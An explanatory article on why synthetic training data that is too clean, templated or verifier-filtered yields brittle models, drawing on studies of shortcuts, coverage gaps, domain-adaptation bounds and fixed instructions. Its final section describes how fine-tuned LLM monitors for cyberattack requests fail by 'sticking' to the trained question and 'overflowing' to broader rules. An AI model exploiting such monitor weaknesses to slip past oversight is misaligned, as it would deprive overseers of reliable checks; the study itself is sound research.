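# Why Clean, Templated or Verifier-Selected Synthetic Training Data Can Make AI Models Brittle

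## What synthetic training data is and how robustness is tested

Synthetic training data consists of examples produced by a model, a simulator or a template rather than collected from people or the world. A model trained on such data can do very well on similar synthetic data but badly on real inputs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on pictures from Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model released in 2025. The classifier correctly labelled 97.9% of held-out Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs, compared with 73.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on real photographs.

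A model is brittle if ordinary changes in its inputs make it perform much worse. Robustness, the opposite, is how well a model maintains its performance under distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs it was trained on and those it receives later. Distribution shift is usually called domain shift when the subject, source or setting changes.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses "synthetic" for anything an automated procedure produces for use in training, including reward scores and worked solutions that a model keeps because they passed a test. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, a survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), describes one well-known success with such data, AlphaGeometry, which learned from 100 million synthetic examples and solved geometry problems at about the level of a human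 olympiad gold medallist.

People use synthetic data mostly for practical reasons. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 people at 14 US organisations between May and August 2024. Nineteen were building generative AI and ten specialised in its responsible use. The builders cited cost, speed, a shortage of real data and control over the dataset's contents. One compared generating attack prompts automatically with hiring security experts, who could spend 45 minutes on a single sample. Another had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but had no such deadline for a synthetic version.

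### A typical pipeline

A company might want software to route its support tickets, such as sending refund requests to billing and broken logins to IT. *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a real system like this, with 39,100 messages in 15 classes. The existing classifier correctly identified 94% of the tickets in the largest class, which had 11,350 messages, but only 33% in the smallest, which had 180. Collecting a few hundred more of the rare tickets could take a long time, whereas a language model can write synthetic ones the same day.

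The team begins by choosing seeds, which are the topics, documents, examples or instructions from which the generator starts. The obvious seeds here are real tickets from the rare class. Liu and colleagues report that Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, was generated from just 21 seed tasks. Xue and colleagues automated the choice of seeds. Their software tried many sets of seed tickets, retrained the classifier on each resulting dataset, and kept the set that gave the best result on real tickets.

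Next the team prompts a generator, the model or program that writes the examples. Some of the practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed controlled this step closely by asking for paraphrases of hand-picked seeds or by imposing a template, a fixed pattern of wording or layout filled with varying content. Others wanted more variety and told the generator to write as a particular persona. The team often chooses the label before the text is written. For example, it asks for a refund request and labels whatever comes back "refund".

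A verifier then selects which examples to keep. It may be a test, a rule, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or another language model acting as judge. Most of its checks are local, meaning that they look at one example at a time for correctness, fluency or format. These checks can be very simple. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a project in which a small model wrote 3,000 patient messages with labels, and 2,799 were kept because software could parse them. For the support tickets, a judge model might also check that each message asks for a refund.

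The team then removes duplicates and any generated tickets that also appear in the test set. It mixes the rest with whatever real tickets it has and trains the classifier. The synthetic fraction of the mixture, called the synthetic share, can range from a small part to all of it.

Software agents can now run most of this loop. In *Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides when to order more synthetic examples and targets the categories where the current model does worst. Fixed rules undo any change that lowers accuracy. On unseen test data, the resulting small models beat two frontier models, each given five examples, on five of ten tasks and matched them on three more. Synthetic examples explain only part of these results, since the system could also tune the training settings or look for more real data.

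### Testing on synthetic and on real data

An in-distribution test draws its examples from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different one. For a classifier trained on generated tickets, more tickets from the same generator are in-distribution, while tickets from the company inbox it was built to handle are out-of-distribution.

Apartsin and Aperstein sort studies by the data used for training and testing. A study can train and test on synthetic data, train on synthetic data and test on real data, or train on a mixture and test on real data. A model trained and tested on real data serves as the baseline. They present thirteen applications, all in clinical communication, and almost all of them train and test on synthetic data alone. One reason is that checking a synthetic training set requires representative real test data, as *Should I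 use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) points out, and a lack of real data may be why the team turned to synthetic data in the first place.

The synthetic-to-real gap is the difference between a model's score on synthetic test data and its score on real test data. For the Qwen-Image classifier, it is 88 percentage points. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a speech recogniser got 2.1% of words wrong on synthetic children's voices and 16.4% wrong on real ones. When real recordings were added to the training data, the error rates were 1.9% and 9.2%, so the gap fell from 14.3 to 7.3 percentage points.

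A separate comparison keeps the real test set fixed and asks how a model trained on synthetic data does against one trained on real data. Here the results vary a great deal:

- In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), a classifier trained on synthetic case notes scored 0.438 on real notes, against 0.528 for one trained on real notes. That is 83% of the real-trained score. The labels on the real notes came from software whose output also shaped the synthetic set, which may flatter the result, although a hand-labelled sample of 250 notes gave a similar ratio.
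- Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, recovered 52% of the real-trained score on one set of student feedback and 60% on another. When they trained on synthetic reviews first and real ones afterwards, the model slightly beat real-only training on the first set (0.784 against 0.767) and about matched it on the other.
- In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), detectors trained only on synthetic samples found between 29% and 49% of the real malware in one family. What they did flag was almost always malware, so a team watching only for false alarms would have been quite happy.

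The classifier trained on Qwen-Image images scored about 14% as high as the one trained on real images. This is an extreme case, and the researchers had prompted the generator with little more than class names.

### Why a held-out synthetic score says little about real inputs

Suppose 10% of real tickets are of a kind the generator never produces, such as forwarded email chains with the actual complaint at the bottom. If a classifier gets 2% of synthetic tickets wrong, and also 2% of the other real tickets, its true error rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, depending on how many of the forwarded chains it misclassifies. Generating more synthetic tickets of the usual kinds will not narrow that range.

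Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a general version of this. They split real inputs into those the generator could have produced and those it could not. If the family of models is flexible enough, it contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on synthetic data and nearly as wrong as possible on the real inputs the generator could not have produced. This holds even when the synthetic and real distributions are arbitrarily close by a standard measure of distance. Performance on real inputs can be guaranteed only under extra assumptions, such as that neither the model's output nor the true answer changes too abruptly between similar inputs.

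Odunlami and colleagues also built such a classifier. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then trained a network on the synthetic images with correct labels and the real photographs with wrong ones. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images but 99.25% of the real photographs. They acknowledge that nobody would train such a network by accident. When they trained 90 different architectures normally, on synthetic images alone, the error rates on synthetic and real images rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

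That looks hard to square with the results from Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who tested thirteen image generators. Five of them are shown here.

| Generator of the training images | Accuracy on its own held-out images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo (2023) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 94.6% | 38.9% |
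| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A developer who chose a generator by its synthetic score would have picked SDXL-Turbo. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of the thirteen on real photographs, ranked eleventh on synthetic ones. The two experiments probably disagree because they varied different things. Odunlami's team compared different networks trained on the same data, while the table compares the same network trained on different data. A synthetic score may therefore help in choosing between networks trained on the same dataset. It is a poor guide to which dataset to use, because each network is tested on images from the generator that made its training data, and images from a generator with little variety make an easy test.

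Shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, make this worse. If the generator opens nearly every refund request with "I am writing to request", a classifier can learn to rely on those words and ignore the rest of the message. Held-out tickets from the same generator open the same way, so the classifier can score well on them using the shortcut alone. Li, Sun and Deng argue that models tend to learn the simplest signal that works, whether or not anyone intended it.

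### Too clean, too templated, too close to the verifier's taste

All of this can happen in a dataset with no bad examples. The problem is often that the examples are too good, and they can be too good in different ways that need different fixes.

Generated tickets may be too clean. They have correct spelling, one problem per message and all the relevant details, while real customers write in fragments, paste in error logs and forget the order number. Apartsin and Aperstein used a local model to rewrite tidy symptom descriptions with repetition, digressions and personal stories. BERT, a standard language classifier, got 98.3% of diagnoses right on the clean text and 79.2% on the noisiest. FLAN-T5 fell less, from 97.1% to 87.1%. Both the clean and the noisy text were synthetic, so accuracy on real patients' descriptions could be higher or lower.

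Synthetic messages may be too templated, with every message going from greeting to problem to polite request. Adding typing errors does not fix this, because the messages still follow the same structure.

The examples may also be too close to what the verifier scores highly. A judging model that gives higher scores to complete and courteous messages will reject "STILL broken??", which is a valid ticket. The remaining data can vary in wording and follow no template, yet represent only customers who write complete, courteous messages. Apartsin and Aperstein add that a critic with the same blind spots as the generator may approve its errors.

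In each case the loss is in the dataset as a whole, and can be described in terms of diversity and coverage. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. Coverage is the share of the kinds of cases a model meets in use that appear in its training data. A thousand differently worded refund requests from patient, articulate customers have some diversity but poor coverage. Adamkiewicz and colleagues similarly distinguish the realism of single images from the realism of the whole distribution. Classifiers trained on real photographs had little trouble recognising the synthetic images, so the individual images were realistic. But when given only a class name, the newer generators produced very similar pictures, with the object in sharp focus at the centre and a plain or blurred background.

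### Model collapse is a different problem

Model collapse is probably the best-known problem with synthetic data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that when models train indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, the tails of the original distribution disappear and the damage is irreversible. The effect appeared in large language models and in two much simpler kinds of generative model. A finite sample from any model tends to under-represent its rarest outputs. A model trained on that sample produces them even less often, and the loss compounds when the next model trains on its output.

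Li, Sun and Deng make the same point using information theory. Let X be the task and Z<sub>t</sub> the model after t rounds. If the next model learns only from Z<sub>t</sub>'s output, then I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X; Z<sub>t</sub>), where I, the mutual information, measures how much information the model contains about the task. No round can increase this information unless real data is mixed in or an outside signal, such as a verifier, is used.

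Unlike model collapse, brittleness can arise from a single round of training on synthetic data. Qwen-Image generated the images once, a separate classifier was trained on them once, and the result was 9.9%. The two problems overlap because rare cases go missing in both, and a team that repeatedly fed a narrow dataset back into its own generator might well get collapse too. But a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A verifier that protects a training loop from collapse may also narrow the data by favouring one style of answer.

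### What worries the people who use it

The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed disagreed about model collapse. Some thought mixing good synthetic data with real data would hold it off, and others expected errors to compound. Their everyday complaints were about control and checking. They most commonly validated a synthetic dataset by reading some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". Several admitted skipping even this to meet deadlines. The interviews are more than two years old and all the builders worked in the United States, so practice may have improved since. Apartsin and Aperstein's survey from August 2026 suggests that testing on real data, at least, is still uncommon in their field.

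One interviewee wanted a generator to produce responses reflecting a range of social stereotypes for a safety test, but "all the responses were about tacos" because a single example in the prompt had mentioned Mexican food and overridden everything else. Any one of those responses might have passed a check for fluency or format, and the fault showed only when somebody read several in a row. Automatic measures of diversity might not have caught it either. Another interviewee's team called the generator a thousand times and counted how many of the results were redundant, but responses on the same topic would do well on that measure if they were worded differently.

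## Why checks on single examples miss brittleness

A pipeline that only checks examples one at a time can tell whether each is correct, but it doesn't measure coverage, which is a property of the whole dataset. For example, a reviewer can decide whether a support ticket's label is right by reading the ticket, but that won't show whether the dataset is missing forwarded email chains.

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to manage prepared actions, such as purchase orders, when the facts or permissions behind them changed. A fixed program worked out the correct decision for every training example. Under one of its rules, an action should go ahead if its original evidence fails but a complete alternative set of evidence survives. The original training scenarios contained no such alternatives. The model learned to predict at least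 99.95% of the tokens in its training answers correctly, but on new scenarios it wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support, even though the prompt stated the rule and gave a worked example.

Three models trained on an enriched set, which did include alternatives, wrongly withdrew 0 or 1 of the 34 actions. The enriched set differed in other ways too, and Abouzahra trained each model only once. Two earlier models trained on the original kind of data made the same mistake on 15 and 16 of 34 actions, so the mistake was probably not a fluke of one training run.

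Another rule required the model to limit the scope of an action when a combination of actions was prohibited. Neither training set contained a prohibited combination. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-3B handled 5 of 19 such cases correctly. Afterwards, the four trained models handled between 0 and 3 correctly, even though their overall agreement with the correct decisions on the same test scenarios rose from 54% to 79–92%. The counts are small, and Abouzahra ran the original model at lower numerical precision, but training on correct data that lacked these cases may have weakened an ability the model already had.

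### When a shortcut fits as well as the intended rule

Training adjusts a model f to reduce its loss, the average penalty for its answers on the n training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an input, y<sub>i</sub> its label and ℓ the penalty. The loss depends only on what f outputs for the training inputs. If the intended rule and a shortcut give the same output for every training input, their losses are equal. Generating more examples on which they agree adds the same amount to both losses.

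*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the intended one on all the training inputs and has a shorter description. It calls the two rules "indistinguishable" from the training data alone. In one example, the intended rule accepts only strings made of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long, all correctly labelled. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that memorises those two strings makes no mistakes on the training set but wrongly rejects 000111.

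The loss does not determine which of the rules a network learns, and Yang and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity usually does. That preference helps as long as the test data resembles the training data. They trained two six-layer networks on the same program-generated arithmetic calculations, each with an exact answer. One network read the whole written-out calculation, and the other read only the sub-problem it was currently solving. On the longest calculations within the training range, both got 99.6% right. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the network that read everything fell to 24.5%, while the other scored 99.3%. Reading everything had allowed the first network to use patterns in the surrounding text, such as an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer.

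The choice can also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. MultiNLI is not a synthetic dataset, so the problem is not limited to synthetic data. The spread is also a reason to be wary of any experiment that trains only one model per dataset, including Abouzahra's.

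### Error as a sum over kinds of case

How much a gap in the data matters depends on how often the missing cases turn up. If real inputs fall into several kinds, then

error in use = Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub>

where q<sub>k</sub> is the share of kind k among real inputs and e<sub>k</sub> is the model's error rate on that kind. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives this formula for two groups whose shares change while everything within each group stays the same. An invented ticket classifier shows what can happen with three kinds.

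| Kind of ticket | Error rate | Share in training data | Share in use | Adds to error on training mix | Adds to error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 95% | 60% | 0.95 points | 0.6 points |
| Pasted error logs | 10% | 5% | 25% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Forwarded email chains | 50% | 0% | 15% | 0 | 7.5 points |
| All tickets | | 100% | 100% | 1.45% | 10.6% |

The classifier's error rate is about seven times as high in use as on the training mix, although every training label is correct and the classifier is no worse at any kind of ticket than before. Forwarded email chains account for 7.5 of the 10.6 points.

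Relying on the synthetic test score would also lead the team to choose the wrong improvement. Halving the error on plain requests would cut the synthetic error from 1.45% to about 0.98%, but the error in use only from 10.6% to 10.3%. Cutting the error on forwarded chains from 50% to 10% would reduce the error in use to 4.6%, but leave the synthetic score unchanged.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) used a simulation to measure how unequal group sizes affect TabPFN, a model that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. Two groups each made up 45% of the labelled rows and two others 5% each, while all four were equally common in the test. Average accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. For a typical test row from a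 small group, only 23% of the model's attention went to labelled rows from the same group, so its answer was based mostly on rows from other groups. Retraining a tiny part of the model raised the same-group share of attention to 56%.

A fix like this needs some examples from the small group. In the ticket example, the team could give pasted error logs more weight, but weighting can't help with forwarded chains because the training data has none.

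The sum also assumes that a kind of ticket is equally hard in its synthetic and real versions. It may not be, if the generator writes tidy error logs and customers paste in 400 lines of junk. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate such causes. Their method splits a fall in performance into three parts:

- familiar but difficult cases have become more common
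- the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed
- the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

Their running example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell because Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already found hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If it fell because Maryland has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, somebody needs to survey them. Cai and colleagues admit that the boundary between familiar and new cases is somewhat arbitrary. Their method also needs some labelled data from the place where the model will be used, so a team with only synthetic tests can't use it.

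### The domain-adaptation bound

Can a team without labelled real data still put a limit on its error? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that choose between two answers. Let S be the source of the training data, here the generator, and T the target, here the real inbox. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a family H satisfies

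ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d̂<sub>HΔH</sub>(U<sub>S</sub>, U<sub>T</sub>) + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

The left-hand side is the error on real inputs. The terms on the right are:

- **ε<sub>S</sub>(h)**, the error on synthetic inputs.
- **d̂<sub>HΔH</sub>(U<sub>S</sub>, U<sub>T</sub>)**, the divergence between a sample of synthetic inputs and a sample of real ones. Take any two classifiers in H, find the inputs on which they disagree, and compare the fraction of each sample that falls there. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of classifiers can produce. Computing it requires no labels.
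- **The square-root term**, an allowance for the finite size of the samples. Each contains m′ inputs, and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the family is.
- **λ**, the sum of the synthetic and real error rates of the single classifier in H that does best on both together.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. On real inputs, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most half the divergence higher on real inputs than on synthetic ones. On synthetic inputs, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

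The ticket example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the classifier only decides whether a ticket is a refund request. Pasted error logs and forwarded chains make up 5% of the training data and 40% of real tickets, a difference of 35 percentage points. If H is flexible enough to contain two classifiers that disagree on exactly those tickets, half the divergence is 35 points. Even with λ at zero and unlimited samples, the bound is 1.45% + 35%, or about 36.5%, while the actual error is 10.6%. The bound would be the same whether the classifier got every forwarded chain right or every one wrong.

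λ causes more trouble, because a small divergence is no comfort if λ is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place training points and real points alternately along a line, a tiny distance ξ apart. All the training points have the label 0 and all the real points the label 1. The permitted classifiers cut the line once, answering 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. The divergence is only ξ, and no point ever has two different labels. Yet the classifier with no training error gets at least 1 − ξ of the real points wrong. λ is also 1 − ξ, but nothing in the unlabelled data would reveal that.

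*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists the obstacles to using bounds of this type. Estimating λ requires labelled real data. The VC dimension of a modern neural network is so large that the sampling term can easily make the bound meaningless. The divergence is intractable to compute for such networks because it requires a search over every pair of classifiers the network could represent.

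Breitholtz and Johansson computed four more tractable bounds on digit and X-ray images. At first all four were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate above 100%. Some became tight when the researchers used part of the training data to set the bound's starting assumptions. But the researchers also assumed that every kind of real input had some chance of appearing in the training data. That assumption fails when a generator never writes forwarded chains.

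Later methods give more useful estimates. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a technique that trains a second classifier, a critic, to agree with the first on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled real ones. The amount of disagreement gives an estimate of how high the first classifier's error on real inputs could be. *ODD* tightens this estimate by discouraging disagreement on real inputs that resemble the training data. It still sets λ to zero by assuming that the same labelling rule holds for both training and real inputs. For synthetic tickets, this means assuming that the generator labels refund requests by the same rule the company uses.

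The most practical part of the 2010 theory is probably its method of approximating the divergence by training a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the two sets differ, but the difference could be a missing kind of ticket or just the generator's frequent use of a particular dash.

### Does ordinary synthetic data strengthen a shortcut?

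None of this shows that synthetic data makes models rely on shortcuts more than real data does. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested for that effect directly in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and mostly did not find it, though they had expected to.

The experiments used MultiNLI as the general task and HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, to test robustness. One shortcut is lexical overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for most such pairs in MultiNLI but the wrong one for the pair about the doctor and the lawyer.

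Both the classifier and the generator were versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Zhang and Pavlick prepared six starting classifiers, trained on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 real examples. The generator received a label and wrote a premise and hypothesis to match, producing 1,819,813 usable examples. Zhang and Pavlick then trained each starting classifier further on datasets of 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, with the three labels equally common. For each size they compared three kinds of data:

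- original MultiNLI examples
- a random sample of the synthetic examples
- a deliberately biased synthetic sample, in which every entailment example had full word overlap and no other example did.

Ordinary synthetic data improved the less trained classifiers' accuracy on MultiNLI, and with enough examples the gain was about as large as from original data. The well-trained classifiers' MultiNLI accuracy barely changed with either kind of data. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that MultiNLI accuracy would rise while HANS accuracy fell, but this happened only for the classifier that started from 20,000 examples. HANS accuracy also fell noticeably for the one that started from 391,722, but not steadily as the dataset grew. In most settings, synthetic data raised HANS accuracy less than original data did, or lowered it more, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than Zhang and Pavlick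 had expected.

With the biased sample, by contrast, accuracy on the HANS pairs that have full word overlap but are not entailments dropped towards zero as training went on.

The word-overlap counts suggest why.

| Data | Label | Examples | With full word overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Entailment | 631,992 | 24,360 | 3.854% |
| Synthetic | Neutral | 562,822 | 690 | 0.123% |
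| Synthetic | Contradiction | 624,999 | 1,504 | 0.241% |
| Original | Entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 | 1.639% |
| Original | Neutral | 130,573 | 69 | 0.053% |
| Original | Contradiction | 130,608 | 172 | 0.132% |

Overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the original, but it predicted the label only slightly better. Of the overlapping examples, 92% were entailments in the synthetic data and 90% in the original, so both datasets contained counterexamples to the shortcut. At these rates, a random sample of 73,080 examples would contain about 90 counterexamples if drawn from the synthetic data and about 45 if drawn from the original. The biased sample contained none, so the shortcut fitted it perfectly.

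Ninety examples out of 73,080 is 0.12% of the data. A filter that discarded them would barely change the average quality score and might raise it, since a sentence pair that shares all its words but isn't an entailment can easily look like a mistake. Some of the 90 may be mistakes, because nobody checked the generator's labels.

Zhang and Pavlick applied no such filter and kept every output from which a simple pattern match could extract a premise and a hypothesis. Their result is good evidence that barely filtered synthetic data need not strengthen this shortcut, but they did not test heavily curated data. They also studied only one task and one model family, and nearly all the classifiers were trained on real data first.

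### What training dynamics add to quality scores

A surface quality score depends only on the text of an example. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, instead measure how a model learns each example. They save the model's predictions at T points during training and calculate three numbers. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the correct label:

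γ(x, y) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(y | x)

Variability is the standard deviation of that probability over the T points, and correctness is the fraction of those points at which the model's top answer was right. An example is easy to learn if it has high confidence and low variability, hard if both are low, and ambiguous if variability is high. Because the model learns from the whole dataset, these numbers depend partly on the other examples in it. The same fluent, correctly labelled refund request could be easy in a set with 5,000 near-copies of it and hard in a set with none.

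Plotting every example by these numbers gives a map to compare with that of a human-written dataset. Lago and colleagues did this for four language tasks. Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, reproduced the human pattern fairly well for sentiment classification but produced no hard examples for emotion classification. On both tasks, most generators produced examples that were easier to learn than human-written ones. Four prompting strategies, including an explicit request for ambiguous examples, had no consistent effect on the maps.

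They also repeated the measurements with other models as the learner. Human-written examples kept roughly the same difficulty, while synthetic ones tended to be easier for some model designs and harder for others. A synthetic dataset that suits the model a team tested may therefore work less well if the team switches to another model.

Lago and colleagues also used the maps to filter training data for five-way sentiment classification. With human data, training on the highest-confidence third instead of the full set lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 56.5%. With data from Gemma 12B, it lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 19.9%, which is about chance level. Training on the third of the Gemma data with the highest correctness gave 42.4%, better than the full set, and was also more accurate on reviews from a different source (47.6% against 44.1%). Some of the low scores may come from failed training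 runs, because even a random third of the data from another generator, Olmo, gave only 17.6%.

A high-confidence example may be easy because the intended rule is simple to apply or because a shortcut gives the answer away, and the three numbers are the same in either case. The numbers also exist only for generated examples, so they can't be used to find what the dataset lacks. If it has no forwarded email chains, for instance, finding that gap requires comparing the dataset with a human-written one or testing the model on held-out sources.

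## Fixed templates and uniform formats

A team can see in advance what gap in coverage a template will leave, because someone on the team wrote it. Suppose a model is trained on 5,000 synthetic support tickets that all carry the same instruction, to reply 1 for billing and 2 for IT. A year later, the company swaps the two numbers and edits the instruction to match. The model will keep working if it uses the instruction, but if it has only learned to write 1 after anything about money, it will still separate billing from IT perfectly and give every ticket the wrong number.

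Training on those tickets does not favour either model. Split each input into the part that never changes, C (the instruction), and the part that does, V (the ticket). Because C has only one value in the training data, it adds nothing to what V already reveals about the answer Y:

I(C; Y | V) = 0

Here I(C; Y | V) is the extra information about Y that C provides to someone who already has V.

This only shows that a model can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss. Most language models can follow an instruction this simple before fine-tuning, and the loss does not require them to stop, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

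### Renamed commands in two games

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two games, using answers produced by search programs.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. The training data contained 3,981 board positions from a 6×6 grid with one box, each with the right next move. The prompt always listed the same four commands: up, down, left and right. In General Points, the player combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. The training data contained 10,000 solved hands, and the prompt always gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10.

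For the tests, Lin and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the puzzles just as hard. They replaced the Sokoban commands with 1 to 4, A to D, or an arbitrary set of symbols (\*, &, 1 and M), and made face cards worth 5 or 7.

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy under the new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. The share of replies that were legal under the new instructions started high and fell quickly, so the models could follow them at first and later stopped doing so.

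A model might also score zero because the unfamiliar instruction confused it too badly to play. To check, Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, in which the prompt contains the new instruction but the scoring is based on the old one. A model that ignores the new instruction scores as well as before in these environments, while one that follows it fails.

They also trained models on varied instructions. Each Sokoban example replaced the four commands with random words and listed what each word meant. In General Points, the values of the three face cards varied between examples. All three might count as 8, for instance, or they might count as 7, 8 and 9, but they never all counted as 5 or all counted as 7.

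| Game and model | Instruction in training | Original instruction | New instructions | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 93% |
| Sokoban, Qwen | Varied | 91% | 92%, 89%, 84% | 0% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 90% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Varied | 91% | 89%, 91%, 85% | 0% |
| General Points, Qwen | Fixed | 61% | 23%, 25% | 1% |
| General Points, Qwen | Varied | 78% | 71%, 70% | 0% |
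| General Points, Llama | Fixed | 71% | 0%, 0% | 68% |
| General Points, Llama | Varied | 82% | 64%, 72% | 0% |

In three of the four pairings, the model trained on a fixed instruction did almost as well in the fake environment as in the ordinary test. It still solved the puzzles and answered in the old vocabulary.

Qwen on General Points is the exception. It scored 1% in the fake environment, so it was not using the old card values. Something other than a frozen instruction must therefore explain most of its fall from 61% to about 24%. Training on varied instructions still raised its scores, even when it was tested with the original instruction.

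Training on varied instructions helped only with the kinds of variation included in training. Models trained this way solved only 6% to 10% of hands when face cards were worth 12, or 11, 12 and 13, which put larger numbers in the hands than any in training. On a 10×10 Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen's score fell from 19% to 9% with varied instructions, while Llama's rose from 8% to 12%.

Training on worked reasoning did help with harder puzzles. Lin and colleagues sampled the reasoning from another model and kept it only when the final answer was correct. Even with a fixed instruction, the training raised accuracy on the larger face cards to between 83% and 86%. It was less reliable for renamed Sokoban commands, where Qwen scored between 22% and 80% and Llama between 21% and 43%. Combining worked reasoning with varied instructions raised accuracy to at least 95% on every set of renamed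 commands.

A team that can't regenerate its data could instead penalise the model for moving its parameters far from their starting values. With the strongest such penalty, Llama scored between 48% and 67% on the renamed Sokoban commands, but its accuracy with the original commands fell from 92% to 77%. In General Points, the same penalty cut its accuracy from 71% to 15%. Lin and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, but for two of the three penalty strengths, the published Sokoban results for Llama and Qwen are identical in every column, which looks like a copying mistake.

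The evidence is limited to two games and two fairly small models. Both games also expose the problem unusually well, because the instruction determines which answer counts as correct.

### Classifiers that keep answering the old question

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found a similar failure in a more ordinary task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to give a single-token answer to a yes-or-no question about a conversation. For one training set of about 50,000 synthetic conversations, the question was whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack or other online crime.

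The generator wrote these conversations from 10 personas and 200 scenarios, with instructions to include typing errors, so they varied a good deal. But scripted errors like these change only V, and the question, C, stayed the same throughout.

After training, Martin and Roger showed the model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes in the conversations involving cyberattacks, although it would have answered correctly before training. They call this "sticking".

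They also observed "overflowing", where a model applies a broader rule than its prompt sets out. With the cyberattack question still in the prompt, the model began to flag conversations about chemical harms and misinformation. The training data did little to prevent this. Its acceptable conversations were about things like security courses and authorised testing, so "is this a cyberattack?" and "is this harmful?" nearly always had the same answer.

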